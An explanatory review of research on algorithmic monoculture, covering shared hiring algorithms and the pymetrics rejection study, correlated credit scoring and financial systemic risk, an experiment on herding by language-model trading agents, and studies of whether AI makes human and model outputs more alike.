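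*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extended the theory to many firms and to applicants with their own preferences. In the model, each firm sees a score equal to the applicant's true value plus some error, and makes offers to everyone above a cut-off that just fills its vacancies. Applicants accept their favourite offer. The number of people hired is the same whether firms share one score or produce separate ones, but different people get the jobs.

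When firms score applicants separately, an applicant needs only one score above the cut-off, so only their highest score matters. With many firms, almost every applicant gets at least one lucky score, so luck evens out and nearly all the jobs go to the best applicants, even if each firm judges poorly. This holds only if very large errors are rare. Hedden and Raghavan cite a later proof by Peng and Garg that if such errors are common, the market does no better than picking people at random.

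Applicants have reasons to like a shared score. Anyone who clears the cut-off at one firm clears it at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their first-choice firm. Sending many applications also helps less than it does when firms judge applicants separately. This matters for fairness because wealthier people often send more applications. Peng and Garg note that US college applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

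Real employers usually fall somewhere between sharing one score and using fully independent ones. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same parts, such as training data or a base model, will fail the same people more often. In one test, they used US census survey records to train three models to predict whether a person had a job, their income relative to the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In one version, all three models were trained on the same sample of people, and in the other, each had its own sample. The models' error rates were nearly identical in the two versions, but sharing a sample generally increased the number of people all three models got wrong.

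Checking averages for racial groups would have missed most of this, because the overlap was much stronger for individuals than for groups. The results for foundation models were mixed. Surprisingly, models trained from scratch on photographs of celebrities failed on the same people more often than models built on a shared foundation model did. The researchers suggest that the foundation model's broader training kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs.

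### Four million applications

For their 2026 hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for large employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not veto the findings.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random profiles in its database. The model then scored applicants from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers count these as rejections because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to read.

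Very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers, although 42 models served more than one company. Most of the models differed because each was trained on data from a different group of employees, but they shared a method and mostly the same games. Pymetrics also reused a person's results for 330 days, so someone who played in an unusual way had the same results at every employer that used pymetrics.

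The researchers calculated an independence baseline to find out how many people would be rejected everywhere by chance. For someone who applied to three positions, the baseline is the chance that three randomly chosen applicants, one for each position, would all be rejected. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the baseline would be about 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten. The researchers used each position's own rate, which is more exact. Of the people in the records who applied to four positions, the models rejected about 10% from all four. Of those who applied to ten, the models rejected 4% from all ten. The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications.

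About 84% of people applied only once, and just 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% figure represents about 21 people. The result for four applications is much more reliable because that group includes 35,712 people.

Neither figure by itself shows that sharing a vendor caused the extra rejections. People who find a job tend to stop applying, so those with many applications may be harder to place than the average applicant. Applicants also differ in ways that independent employers would notice. If half of them had a 20% chance of rejection at each position and the other half had a 64% chance, with every decision otherwise independent, the average rejection rate would be 42%, as in the records, but more than 8% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four. Separately written programs failed together on difficult inputs for the same reason.

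### Scoring the same people with 495 models

A simulation avoids the problem of who keeps applying. The researchers picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run them through every applicable model, which produced results for 939 people and 495 models. Everyone in the results got recommendations from some models, and the person with the fewest got them from 52, or about 11%.

That person would still have had about a 33% chance of being rejected on all ten applications to randomly chosen models, and about a 6% chance with 25 applications.

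Since nobody applies to every job, the researchers also ran a more realistic version. They limited each person to models that had screened someone who applied to at least one of the same positions, which left 145 models on average. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the systemic rejection rate below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently. A recommendation only gets an applicant considered by a recruiter, so reaching an interview would take more applications. People in the records had applied to an average of 1.24 positions.

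This is better evidence that the models' decisions overlapped than the raw records are. It also shows that models from one vendor can judge the same person differently. The decisions of models trained on different employers' staff differed enough that everyone in the sample was rated acceptable by at least one model.

The study also found racial disparities, but they failed the usual US test only when the researchers looked at each position separately. Under that test, a group's rate should be at least four fifths of the most successful group's. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which passes. But 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed the test for Black applicants. Only 40% of applicants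 had stated their race, and the study can't show that sharing a vendor caused the disparities.

### The comparison with 108 other firms

Bommasani and colleagues checked whether employers without a common vendor also reject the same people. They used an earlier experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US firms between 2019 and 2021 and recorded which ones got a call back. The independence baseline fitted these data well.

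| Number of applications | Invented applicants | Rejected everywhere | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 318 | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 124 | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline's team rarely sent the same CV twice, so Bommasani and colleagues treated CVs as one applicant if they shared a name, race, gender, age group and a few other traits. Kline's team had chosen the remaining details to make the CVs equally appealing to each employer, which removed most of the differences in quality that employers might have agreed on. Real applicants differ much more, so even human managers who never conferred would probably reject some of them more often than the baseline predicts.

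Some of the 108 firms used screening algorithms, probably from several vendors. The study therefore compares one vendor with a mixture of people and software, and its result cannot be attributed to human judgement alone. The jobs and success rates also differed. About a quarter of Kline's applications got a callback, while pymetrics recommended more than half of those it screened.

A fairer baseline would have several recruiters and several models judge the same real applicants separately. Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Houser and colleagues that comes closer to this. It found that language models agree with each other about CVs more than human resources professionals do, which supports the idea that people bring more variety, at least compared with language models. But people may disagree more partly because they read carelessly, and an applicant rejected elsewhere who gets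 through because a recruiter was careless is no better suited to the job.

People can also create uniformity without machine learning. In an interview published by Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), the researchers mention simple rules such as requiring a degree or three years' experience.

The pymetrics study has other limits that a human baseline would not remove. It covers a single vendor, whose games may behave quite differently from software that reads CVs. It records recommendations but not whom employers hired. It also does not measure how well anyone would have done the job, so it cannot show how many rejections were mistakes or whether, as Kleinberg and Raghavan claim, sharing an algorithm lowers the quality of hires.

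### Whether it matters who is left out

Raghavan helped start the debate about monoculture in 2021, but in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* he and Brian Hedden argue that most objections to it fail. Their main point is that when the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the 2022 and 2026 studies, cares more about who gets considered. She thinks people screened out by every algorithm could reasonably reject the arrangement if a cheap alternative would let more people have their applications read by a human.

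Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting through screening is worth little to someone who does not get the job, especially if they never learn that they got through. They compare screening to a sports season, in which a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance to win the championship when the season began.

Separating screening from hiring resolves part of this disagreement. The pymetrics models recommended everyone who scored above 0.5, so more varied models could have given more people at least one recommendation, though they could not have created more jobs. Variety in screening therefore spreads out the chance of being considered. Whether that is a real benefit depends partly on whether recruiters would then choose different people.

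Another worry is that a single shared algorithm might shut out a whole group. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. A single biased algorithm could rank every member of a small group in the bottom ten, whereas 90 separate algorithms are very unlikely to do so. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a group can miss out under separate algorithms even if none of them ranks it last. A candidate whom all 90 firms rank second can end up with no job if every firm has a different favourite. These examples show that monoculture does not always make a group more likely to be excluded, but they leave open whether it matters when a particular bias is widespread. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the answer depends on assumptions about the algorithms.

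Critics also fear that the same people will be left out year after year, with no way to improve their chances. Hedden and Raghavan think this describes a caricature, because a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and experience. Their example of the caricature is a system that forwards an applicant's scores from one firm to the next. Pymetrics did something close to this when it reused game results for 330 days. An applicant who did badly could not practise and try again before the next application, although a different employer's model might weigh the same results differently.

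In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) follow the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin in treating a screening test as a bottleneck. They judge it by how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls access to those opportunities. They imagine a society in which a single test at the age of 16 decides who can become a warrior, the only role that brings wealth and respect. Even a perfectly accurate test would leave those who failed it with no other route to a good life. Because this argument does not depend on the test making errors, more accurate AI would not answer it. The argument supports having several routes to good jobs, but it does not require human assessors on each one.

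The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns learning, because a firm never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done. They simulated firms that hired from the same 100 candidates over 200 rounds and learned from how everyone's hires performed. Firms that started with different evidence about the candidates made better hires over time than firms that started with the same evidence. But one shared algorithm that started with all of the different firms' evidence combined made better hires still. The range of evidence improved hiring, and a single system could use it if somebody collected it. Hedden and Raghavan admit that asking every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of building the algorithm.

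They also point out that a shared algorithm is easier to inspect than many separate decision-makers. The 2026 study, for example, scored the same 939 people with 495 models, which no one could do with 495 managers.

### Managers, several vendors or a lottery

Returning all screening to human managers would be expensive, and the gain in variety is uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan cite research in which managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. With 2,404 applications per position, managers would probably also use simple rules, which would make their decisions more alike.

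Using several vendors can reduce the problem but not remove it. Suppose every firm interviews the quarter of applicants whom its software ranks highest. If all the firms share one ranking, three quarters of applicants get no interviews, and any difference between vendors' rankings lowers that share. But the number of vendors is a poor guide to how much the results vary, since models from one company can give different results, as those at pymetrics did, and models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

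Firms might also keep a shared algorithm but use its scores differently. If ten firms can each interview one person and all invite the top scorer, nine of the interviews are wasted. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that firms that take their rivals into account spread out over more candidates and come close to the best possible combined result for firms and applicants. But a firm generally cannot tell from its own records which candidates its rivals are pursuing, so the platform that supplies the scores would have to reveal this.

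AI agents may be bad at making different choices from one another on their own. Ballestero and colleagues asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a letter, and rewarded them for giving a different answer from their partner's. Two people gave the same answer 4% of the time, compared with 27% for two copies of the same model. The models did better when the researchers told them to list many answers and pick one at random.

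That result favours deliberate randomness, which is also Creel's preferred remedy for hiring. Suppose recruiters at each employer also read a random 5% of the applications that its algorithm rejects. For an average pymetrics position, that would add about 50 applications to the roughly 1,400 that the algorithm recommends. An applicant whom the algorithms reject at ten employers would have a 40% chance of reaching at least one recruiter, and after 25 employers the chance would be 72%. Each employer has to make its own draw, because a single draw by the vendor for all its clients would let the same people through everywhere.

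A lottery spreads opportunities but adds no information about who would be good at the job. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, separate managers improve the quality of hires because each brings new evidence. The recruiters who read the extra applications could supply such evidence, as could a second screening algorithm that uses different information.

### Unfairness to applicants and fragility of the market

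Employers can fill all their vacancies while rejecting the same suitable people, so systemic rejection does not show that the labour market as a whole has become fragile. A vendor's failure can disrupt hiring at every employer that uses its algorithms without putting any particular applicants at a disadvantage.

Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023 more than 60% of the 100 largest US companies used algorithms from another vendor, HireVue. They warn that a long outage there could delay hiring at thousands of employers, but they do not measure this danger. A lottery among rejected applications would not help during an outage, because employers would need the vendor's scores to identify the rejected applications. Employers would need a second vendor that did not rely on the same computing services, or enough recruiters to take over temporarily.

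A sudden change in what jobs require would be harder to notice than an outage, since the software would keep producing scores. Pymetrics trained its models to identify suitable applicants using data from people already in the job, so such a change across many jobs could have made many models wrong at once. The records cover the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which changed many jobs within weeks, but the study does not compare recommendations from before and after it.

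## Evidence from credit scoring and financial markets

If many lenders use the same model and it is too harsh on people who recently changed jobs, those people cannot borrow from any of them. This resembles systemic rejection in hiring. If the model is too lenient, the lenders all make the same kinds of bad loans and lose money together. They may then all stop lending, which could also hurt people who never dealt with the model.

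### Uniform lending before machine learning

Different lenders judged the same person similarly long before they used machine learning. Credit bureaus collect records of loans, card balances and missed payments from lenders and sell them to other lenders. The United States has three large bureaus, so thousands of lenders see much the same information. Many also buy the same credit score, which summarizes that information. The company now called FICO introduced a general credit score in 1989, and in 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, began recommending it.

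Scores from different formulas agree closely too. In 2012 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau compared several scoring models on 200,000 files from each of the three credit bureaus. Correlations were generally above 0.9, but any two models put 20–27% of people in different risk categories. Suppose two lenders use scores that correlate at 0.9, and each refuses the lowest-scoring 20% of applicants. If the scores follow bell curves, both lenders refuse about 15% of applicants, compared with 4% if they decided independently. Some of these shared refusals are correct, because some applicants cannot afford a loan.

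These figures describe credit scores rather than lending decisions. Bommasani and colleagues say their hiring records are the first to show real algorithmic outcomes for the same applicant across several employers, and there seems to be no comparable study of lenders. Kleinberg and Raghavan list lending among the fields where people worry about a shared algorithm, but their argument is theoretical. A credit bureau could probably fill part of the gap, since its files show when a lender checked someone's record and whether a new account followed.

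### Errors and gaps that follow a borrower

A mistake in a credit bureau's file can affect an applicant at every lender that buys the file. In a 2012 study for the US Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 people checked their reports from all three bureaus. About one in five got a correction to at least one report after disputing it, and for about one in twenty the correction raised their score enough to put them in a better risk category. The study measured how often errors occur, but it did not follow people from lender to lender to count the refusals that resulted.

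Mortgage lenders have long had a partial safeguard that doesn't depend on human judgement, which is to collect scores from all three credit bureaus and use the middle one. If a mistake at one bureau gives an applicant scores of 640, 720 and 725, the lender uses 720. This doesn't help if a debt collector reports the same false debt to all three. But shared files can be corrected, unlike the private prejudices of many separate loan officers. Once an applicant gets a false debt removed, it no longer counts against them at any lender.

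A thin file, one with few past loans, is harder to fix. In 2021 the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that credit scores predict default less precisely for low-income and minority borrowers, mainly because their files contain less information, not because the scoring formula fits them badly. A second model trained on the same files would therefore add little. A lender could learn more from rent payments, whether a person or a program reviewed them. Without that extra information, the gap can sustain itself, because a person whom every lender refuses never builds the record needed for approval.

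The effects can also spread beyond lending. Jain and colleagues point out that some employers have, controversially, used credit scores to predict how well applicants would do a job. A false debt could then prevent someone from getting either a loan or the wages that would have made the loan unnecessary.

### More approvals, good and bad

Hedden and Raghavan's defence of shared hiring algorithms relies on a fixed number of jobs. It is weaker for lending, because a lender with enough money can approve everyone above its cut-off. Varied scoring can therefore increase the total number of loans, but some of the extra loans will be bad.

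Suppose 1,000 people each apply to three lenders, and 900 of them would repay. Each lender wrongly refuses 10% of the good borrowers and wrongly approves 20% of the bad ones. If all three lenders share a model, 810 good borrowers and 20 bad ones can get a loan. If the lenders err independently, about 899 good borrowers and 49 bad ones can. The 89 additional good borrowers benefit, but if a default costs more than about three times what a repaid loan earns, the lenders as a whole do worse. They would probably respond by raising their cut-offs or interest rates, which would undo some of the good borrowers' gains.

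### How one mistake becomes a common exposure

Firms have a common exposure when they hold loans or investments that lose value for the same reason. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May argued that when banks each spread their investments to reduce their own risk, they can end up holding the same things, which makes a collapse of the whole system more likely.

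For example, suppose the yearly results of two kinds of loan are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and a bank fails if its result is at least two times that standard deviation below average.

| What the two banks hold | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of loan each, not the same kind | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Half of each kind | 0.23% | 0.23% |

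Spreading the loans makes each bank about ten times safer but makes a joint failure more than four times as likely. Sensible bankers following the same textbook advice would produce this result without any algorithm.

Sharing a model gives banks another way to all be wrong at once. Suppose ten lenders each have £1 billion in loans and £60 million of capital to absorb losses. They all buy a model that predicts a 2% loss on loans to self-employed drivers, when the true figure in a recession is 20%. The loans look like a bargain, so each lender puts £250 million into them. When the recession comes, each loses £50 million instead of the expected £5 million. If only one lender had used the model, the other nine could have taken over its customers. But all ten are nearly out of capital, so they stop lending at the same time, and borrowers who relied on renewing their loans default as well. If the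 lenders then sell what they own to raise cash, prices fall and firms that never used the model also lose money.

Real markets have gone through the last part of this sequence, though AI has not been shown to be the cause. In August 2007, several hedge funds with similar statistical trading strategies suffered large losses within days, and the economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that one fund's rapid selling had started the losses. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that hedge funds with similar strategies hold many government bonds bought with borrowed money. Market contacts told the Bank that the funds' efforts to cut their borrowing had helped to push up French government borrowing costs. The effect on other countries' bonds was limited.

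Gary Gensler, who later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Lily Bailey warned in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020) that AI could make such similarity more common. They thought firms might rely on the same data and similar model designs, and that the few people able to build the models might have learned the same methods. Their paper describes ways a crisis could develop but does not measure how alike firms' models are. Bank staff who all learned the same approach could be as alike as the models.

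### What authorities have measured

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports on a survey carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority. About 100 firms completed the survey, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood those systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Fewer than one in ten expected AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) to execute trades in the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself.

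Official warnings go further than these measurements. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, describes common weaknesses in models and correlated trading as possible. A year later, the Bank's deputy governor gave a cautious assessment of current AI use in a letter to Parliament (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

| Statement | Kind of evidence | Source |
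|---|---|---|
| 80% of surveyed firms use AI agents, but 2% give them much autonomy | Measured, from firms' own reports | 凤凰网 |
| Three suppliers account for 79% of reported cloud and computing arrangements | Measured, from firms' own reports | 凤凰网 |
| Firms do not yet use advanced AI in a way that threatens the whole system | Official judgement | Breeden |
| Weaknesses in widely used models could make many firms misjudge the same risks | Warning | Bank of England |
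| AI trading could lead firms to hold similar positions and amplify a shock | Warning | Bank of England |

The available figures measure how far firms share suppliers, not how far they share judgement. CMS's *BoE/FCA* reports that in the 2024 survey the three largest suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, but only 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. On those figures, firms were more likely to lose service together than to make the same wrong decision. Such a failure happened in July 2024, when a faulty update to widely used security software disabled computers around the world. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* puts the losses at about $5.4 billion. People with varied opinions would have helped only where they could do the work without the computers.

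Correlated decisions are harder to observe. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators from major economies, listed correlations between markets among AI's possible dangers. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the Board as saying that such dangers are "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because data are scarce. Breeden writes that the Bank is working with other countries on simulations of when AI trading agents would act alike.

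### An experiment in which AI herded less

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve working paper by Hansen and Lee (2025), reports an experimental result that is surprising given the warnings. Hansen and Lee had AI agents repeat a trading task that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had given to 32 finance professionals in London. The agents ran on four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

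Traders bought or sold an asset that was worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each got a private signal that was right 70% of the time, and could see the price and all earlier trades. They said what they would do with a good signal and what they would do with a bad one. A computer then carried out one trader's decision and adjusted the price, which started at 50.

In the first version of the task, the price adjusted fully to each trade, so following one's own signal was always the best choice. In the second, the price was set as if there was only a 15% chance that anything had happened to change the asset's value, so it moved slowly. After two purchases it was only about 58. But traders knew the earlier buyers had probably received good signals, so even a trader with a bad signal should have valued the asset at about 69 and bought it. Economists call this optimal herding, because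 copying others is the profitable choice.

Hansen and Lee updated the paper in 2026 and reported these shares of decisions:

| Decision | People, first version | AI, first version | People, second version | AI, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal, good or bad | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
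| Do nothing whatever the signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trade against the signal | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

AI agents never followed the crowd in either version, and Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals did so in only about 5% of decisions in the first version and 6% in the second. The difference in herding between people and AI was therefore small. Making the same trade whatever the signal is a broader category than herding, because it also includes trading against the crowd.

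### Why less herding was not more variety

The AI agents avoided herding largely because they ignored other traders' decisions. In about 63% of their explanations, they valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, regardless of earlier trades. In the second version, a Claude 3.7 agent used these values when the price was 62 after several purchases, and planned to sell if its signal was bad. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have planned to buy after either signal.

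Agents that share this mistake can act together without copying one another. If the price rises above 70, every agent that values the asset at 70 or less will sell, whatever its signal. In one round of the first version, all the Claude 3.5 agents decided not to trade on a bad signal because the price was exactly 30. A test for herding would not count that as a failure, but this kind of shared error matters for robustness.

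Hansen and Lee also tried telling the agents when herding would be profitable, as a rough stand-in for how a bank might tune a model. In the second version, the agents then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units. When the researchers simulated longer markets with these agents, prices usually approached the true value faster than with ordinary agents. In a few simulations, however, a wrong early signal led agents to copy one another and push the price to the wrong extreme. After 100 periods, the error was at most 0.13 in three quarters of the simulations, but 99.99 in the worst one. If firms tune AI for profit, markets could therefore be more accurate on most days but occasionally fail completely.

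When green meant good and red meant bad, the agents followed their signals almost every time. The most worrying result was that Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong when the researchers reversed the colours, even though they explained the new meaning. Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd, Nova Pro mostly decided correctly, and Claude 3.7 still followed its signals almost every time. If every trader in a market had used Claude 3.5, they would all have been wrong, while a mix of models would have included some traders who still acted correctly. Nobody ran the reversed test on people, so the result supports using a variety of models but doesn't show whether including people would have helped.

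Liu, discussing *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, raises further doubts about whether the experiment applies to real markets. Each agent received its own private signal, whereas nearly all the information available to real AI models is public. The human results date from before 2009, and the professionals who help train models may have taught them not to herd. The models are also now old. Later work is less reassuring. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that AI traders show pronounced versions of known human tendencies and act on their expectations more consistently than people do. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that markets with AI traders can behave in many different ways, which makes it hard to predict whether a price bubble will form.

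Market stress is the most important condition to test, but according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has tested whether AI agents act more alike under it. If they do, the loss of diversification could be large. By the formula for the variance of an average, 100 firms whose losses correlate at 0.1 spread risk as well as about nine independent firms. If a crisis raised the correlation to 0.6, they would spread it only as well as about 1.7 independent firms.

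People don't reliably act differently from one another in a crisis either. In 2021 many small investors bought shares in the retailer GameStop because others were buying them. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank, many of them technology firms whose investors knew one another, tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Replacing AI traders with people would therefore not guarantee varied behavior when it was needed.

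### The cost of varied loan officers

Loan officers often differ for reasons unrelated to whether a borrower will repay. Kristle Cortés, Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found in 2016 that US lenders approved more loans on sunny days and fewer on overcast ones, especially where officers had more discretion. The weather makes an officer inconsistent from day to day and can make every officer in a town err in the same direction.

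Prejudice can be just as widely shared. From the 1930s the US Federal Housing Administration generally refused to insure mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, which gave separate lenders the same reason to turn away the same people. Algorithms have not ended unequal treatment. Robert Bartlett and colleagues reported in 2022 that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than other borrowers of equal risk. For one major class of mortgages, the gap was about as large at algorithmic online lenders as at traditional ones.

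The evidence on accuracy favours algorithms. In a randomised experiment at a car-loan company, Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams found that loans approved by an algorithm were 10.2% more profitable than those approved by people and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Hansen and Lee cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which AI scoring increased approvals in an underserved population and reduced defaults, because it used weak signals that human assessors might miss or judge inconsistently.

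Averaging several officers' judgments could cancel some of their inconsistency, but a bank normally assigns one officer to an application. If a model's error variance is 1, each officer's is 4, and the officers' errors correlate at 0.2, the bank would need to average the judgments of 16 officers on every application to match the model. With one officer per application, the bank bears the full cost of that officer's mistakes, and applicants who can keep applying elsewhere benefit from the differences between officers.

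Some differences in human judgment are valuable because they reflect information missing from the credit file. For example, a loan officer who knows that a café's takings fell because of roadworks outside can approve a sound loan that every model would refuse. Differences caused by irrelevant factors such as the weather don't have this benefit, because an officer who approves a loan because the sun is shining will also approve one for a café that is about to close.

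## Studies of whether people stay varied when they use AI

The loan officer who knows about the roadworks can correct a model only by judging the café separately. If the officer asks the bank's AI first and adopts its answer, their knowledge of the street adds nothing. Human variety therefore protects a system only if people stay varied when they use AI. Some experiments suggest that AI makes people's work more alike, but the effect is often small, and at least one large experiment found the opposite.

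### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI. Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) than stories written alone. For writers who could get one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%.

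The researchers measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI-generated idea made a story 0.87 points more similar to the average of the other stories in its group, and access to five made it 0.72 points more similar. Scores among writers without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range, which does not mean that the stories became a tenth more alike. All the ideas came from one model, so writers who used a mixture of models might have converged less.

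Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues got a different result in a 2025 experiment with more than 800 people in over 40 countries. Participants saw earlier ideas, some of them from ChatGPT, before suggesting their own, and their suggestions became examples for later participants. Showing people many AI ideas made the whole collection more varied but did not make individual ideas more creative. The results may differ because, without AI, these participants would have seen other people's ideas, while Doshi and Hauser's writers would have started from their own.

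### How alike different models' answers are

People who use different models may still converge if the models give similar suggestions. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71–0.82, compared with 0.1–0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

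Answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline for judging whether models repeat ideas, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models in Jiang and colleagues' study. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a method meant to increase variety. The models seem to repeat ideas, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

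When asked for a metaphor involving time, for example, the 43 models compared time to a river in 90% of their answers. Fifteen newer models did so in about 80% of answers to a similar request. Across twelve topics, the strongest instructions to avoid clichés or the obvious answer cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the researchers could classify, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

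Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers, and time as a river is also one of the oldest human metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues paid online workers for a small set of human answers but left them out because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. If they were right, the number of contributors to a dataset can already be a poor guide to its human variety.

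### Published writing and research topics

Published work provides evidence from outside experiments. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues reported in 2025 that some style words, such as "delves", suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT appeared. From more than 15 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024, they estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those from 2024. This shows that many scientists now share a writing aid, but they can use the same words to report different findings.

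In 2026, Qianyue Hao and colleagues published an analysis of 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but research that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics. The analysis spans several decades, so most of the AI it covers was older machine learning rather than chatbots. AI may have drawn scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, or scientists may have adopted it mainly where such data already existed. Scientists chose whether to use AI, so the figures cannot separate these explanations.

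### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Forecasting tests robustness more directly than writing does, because researchers can check the answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro tested whether models' errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. Removing 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the average almost unchanged, at 0.78.

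The figure of 0.77 is weak evidence that the models think alike. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every forecaster's error on a question therefore contains the same outcome. If two forecasters' numbers are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, the correlation between their errors is

variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts)

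Suppose half the questions resolve as yes, which gives the outcomes a variance of 0.25. If two people pick their forecasts at random between 0 and 1, each person's forecasts have a variance of about 0.083. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.75, almost the same as the models'. If both people always answered 50%, their errors would have a correlation of 1.

The figure still indicates that averaging the three models would help little, but it cannot show whether they share more mistakes than people do. The human range of 0.1–0.3 that Spiro cites comes from other tasks. A fairer comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions and analyse questions that resolved yes separately from those that resolved no, so that differences in outcome could not raise the correlation.

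To test whether the models influenced the crowd, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But the models' forecasts and the crowd's later forecasts were both closer to the truth than the crowd's earlier ones, and after Spiro accounted for this, no clear influence remained. When a model's forecast was 10 percentage points above the crowd's, the crowd moved up by an estimated 0.23 points (95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.73).

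The test had only 23% power, so it would detect an effect of the estimated size about one time in four. Spiro calculates that a good test would need about 500 questions. The timing is another weakness. The later forecasts date from soon after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for only about two months and the three models in the study did not yet exist. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled. Their combined forecast had a squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model. Less experienced people might copy a model more readily.

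Spiro also found no drop in the variance of the crowd's forecasts. But each forecast already combines many people's estimates, so the test cannot show whether individual forecasters began to agree more.

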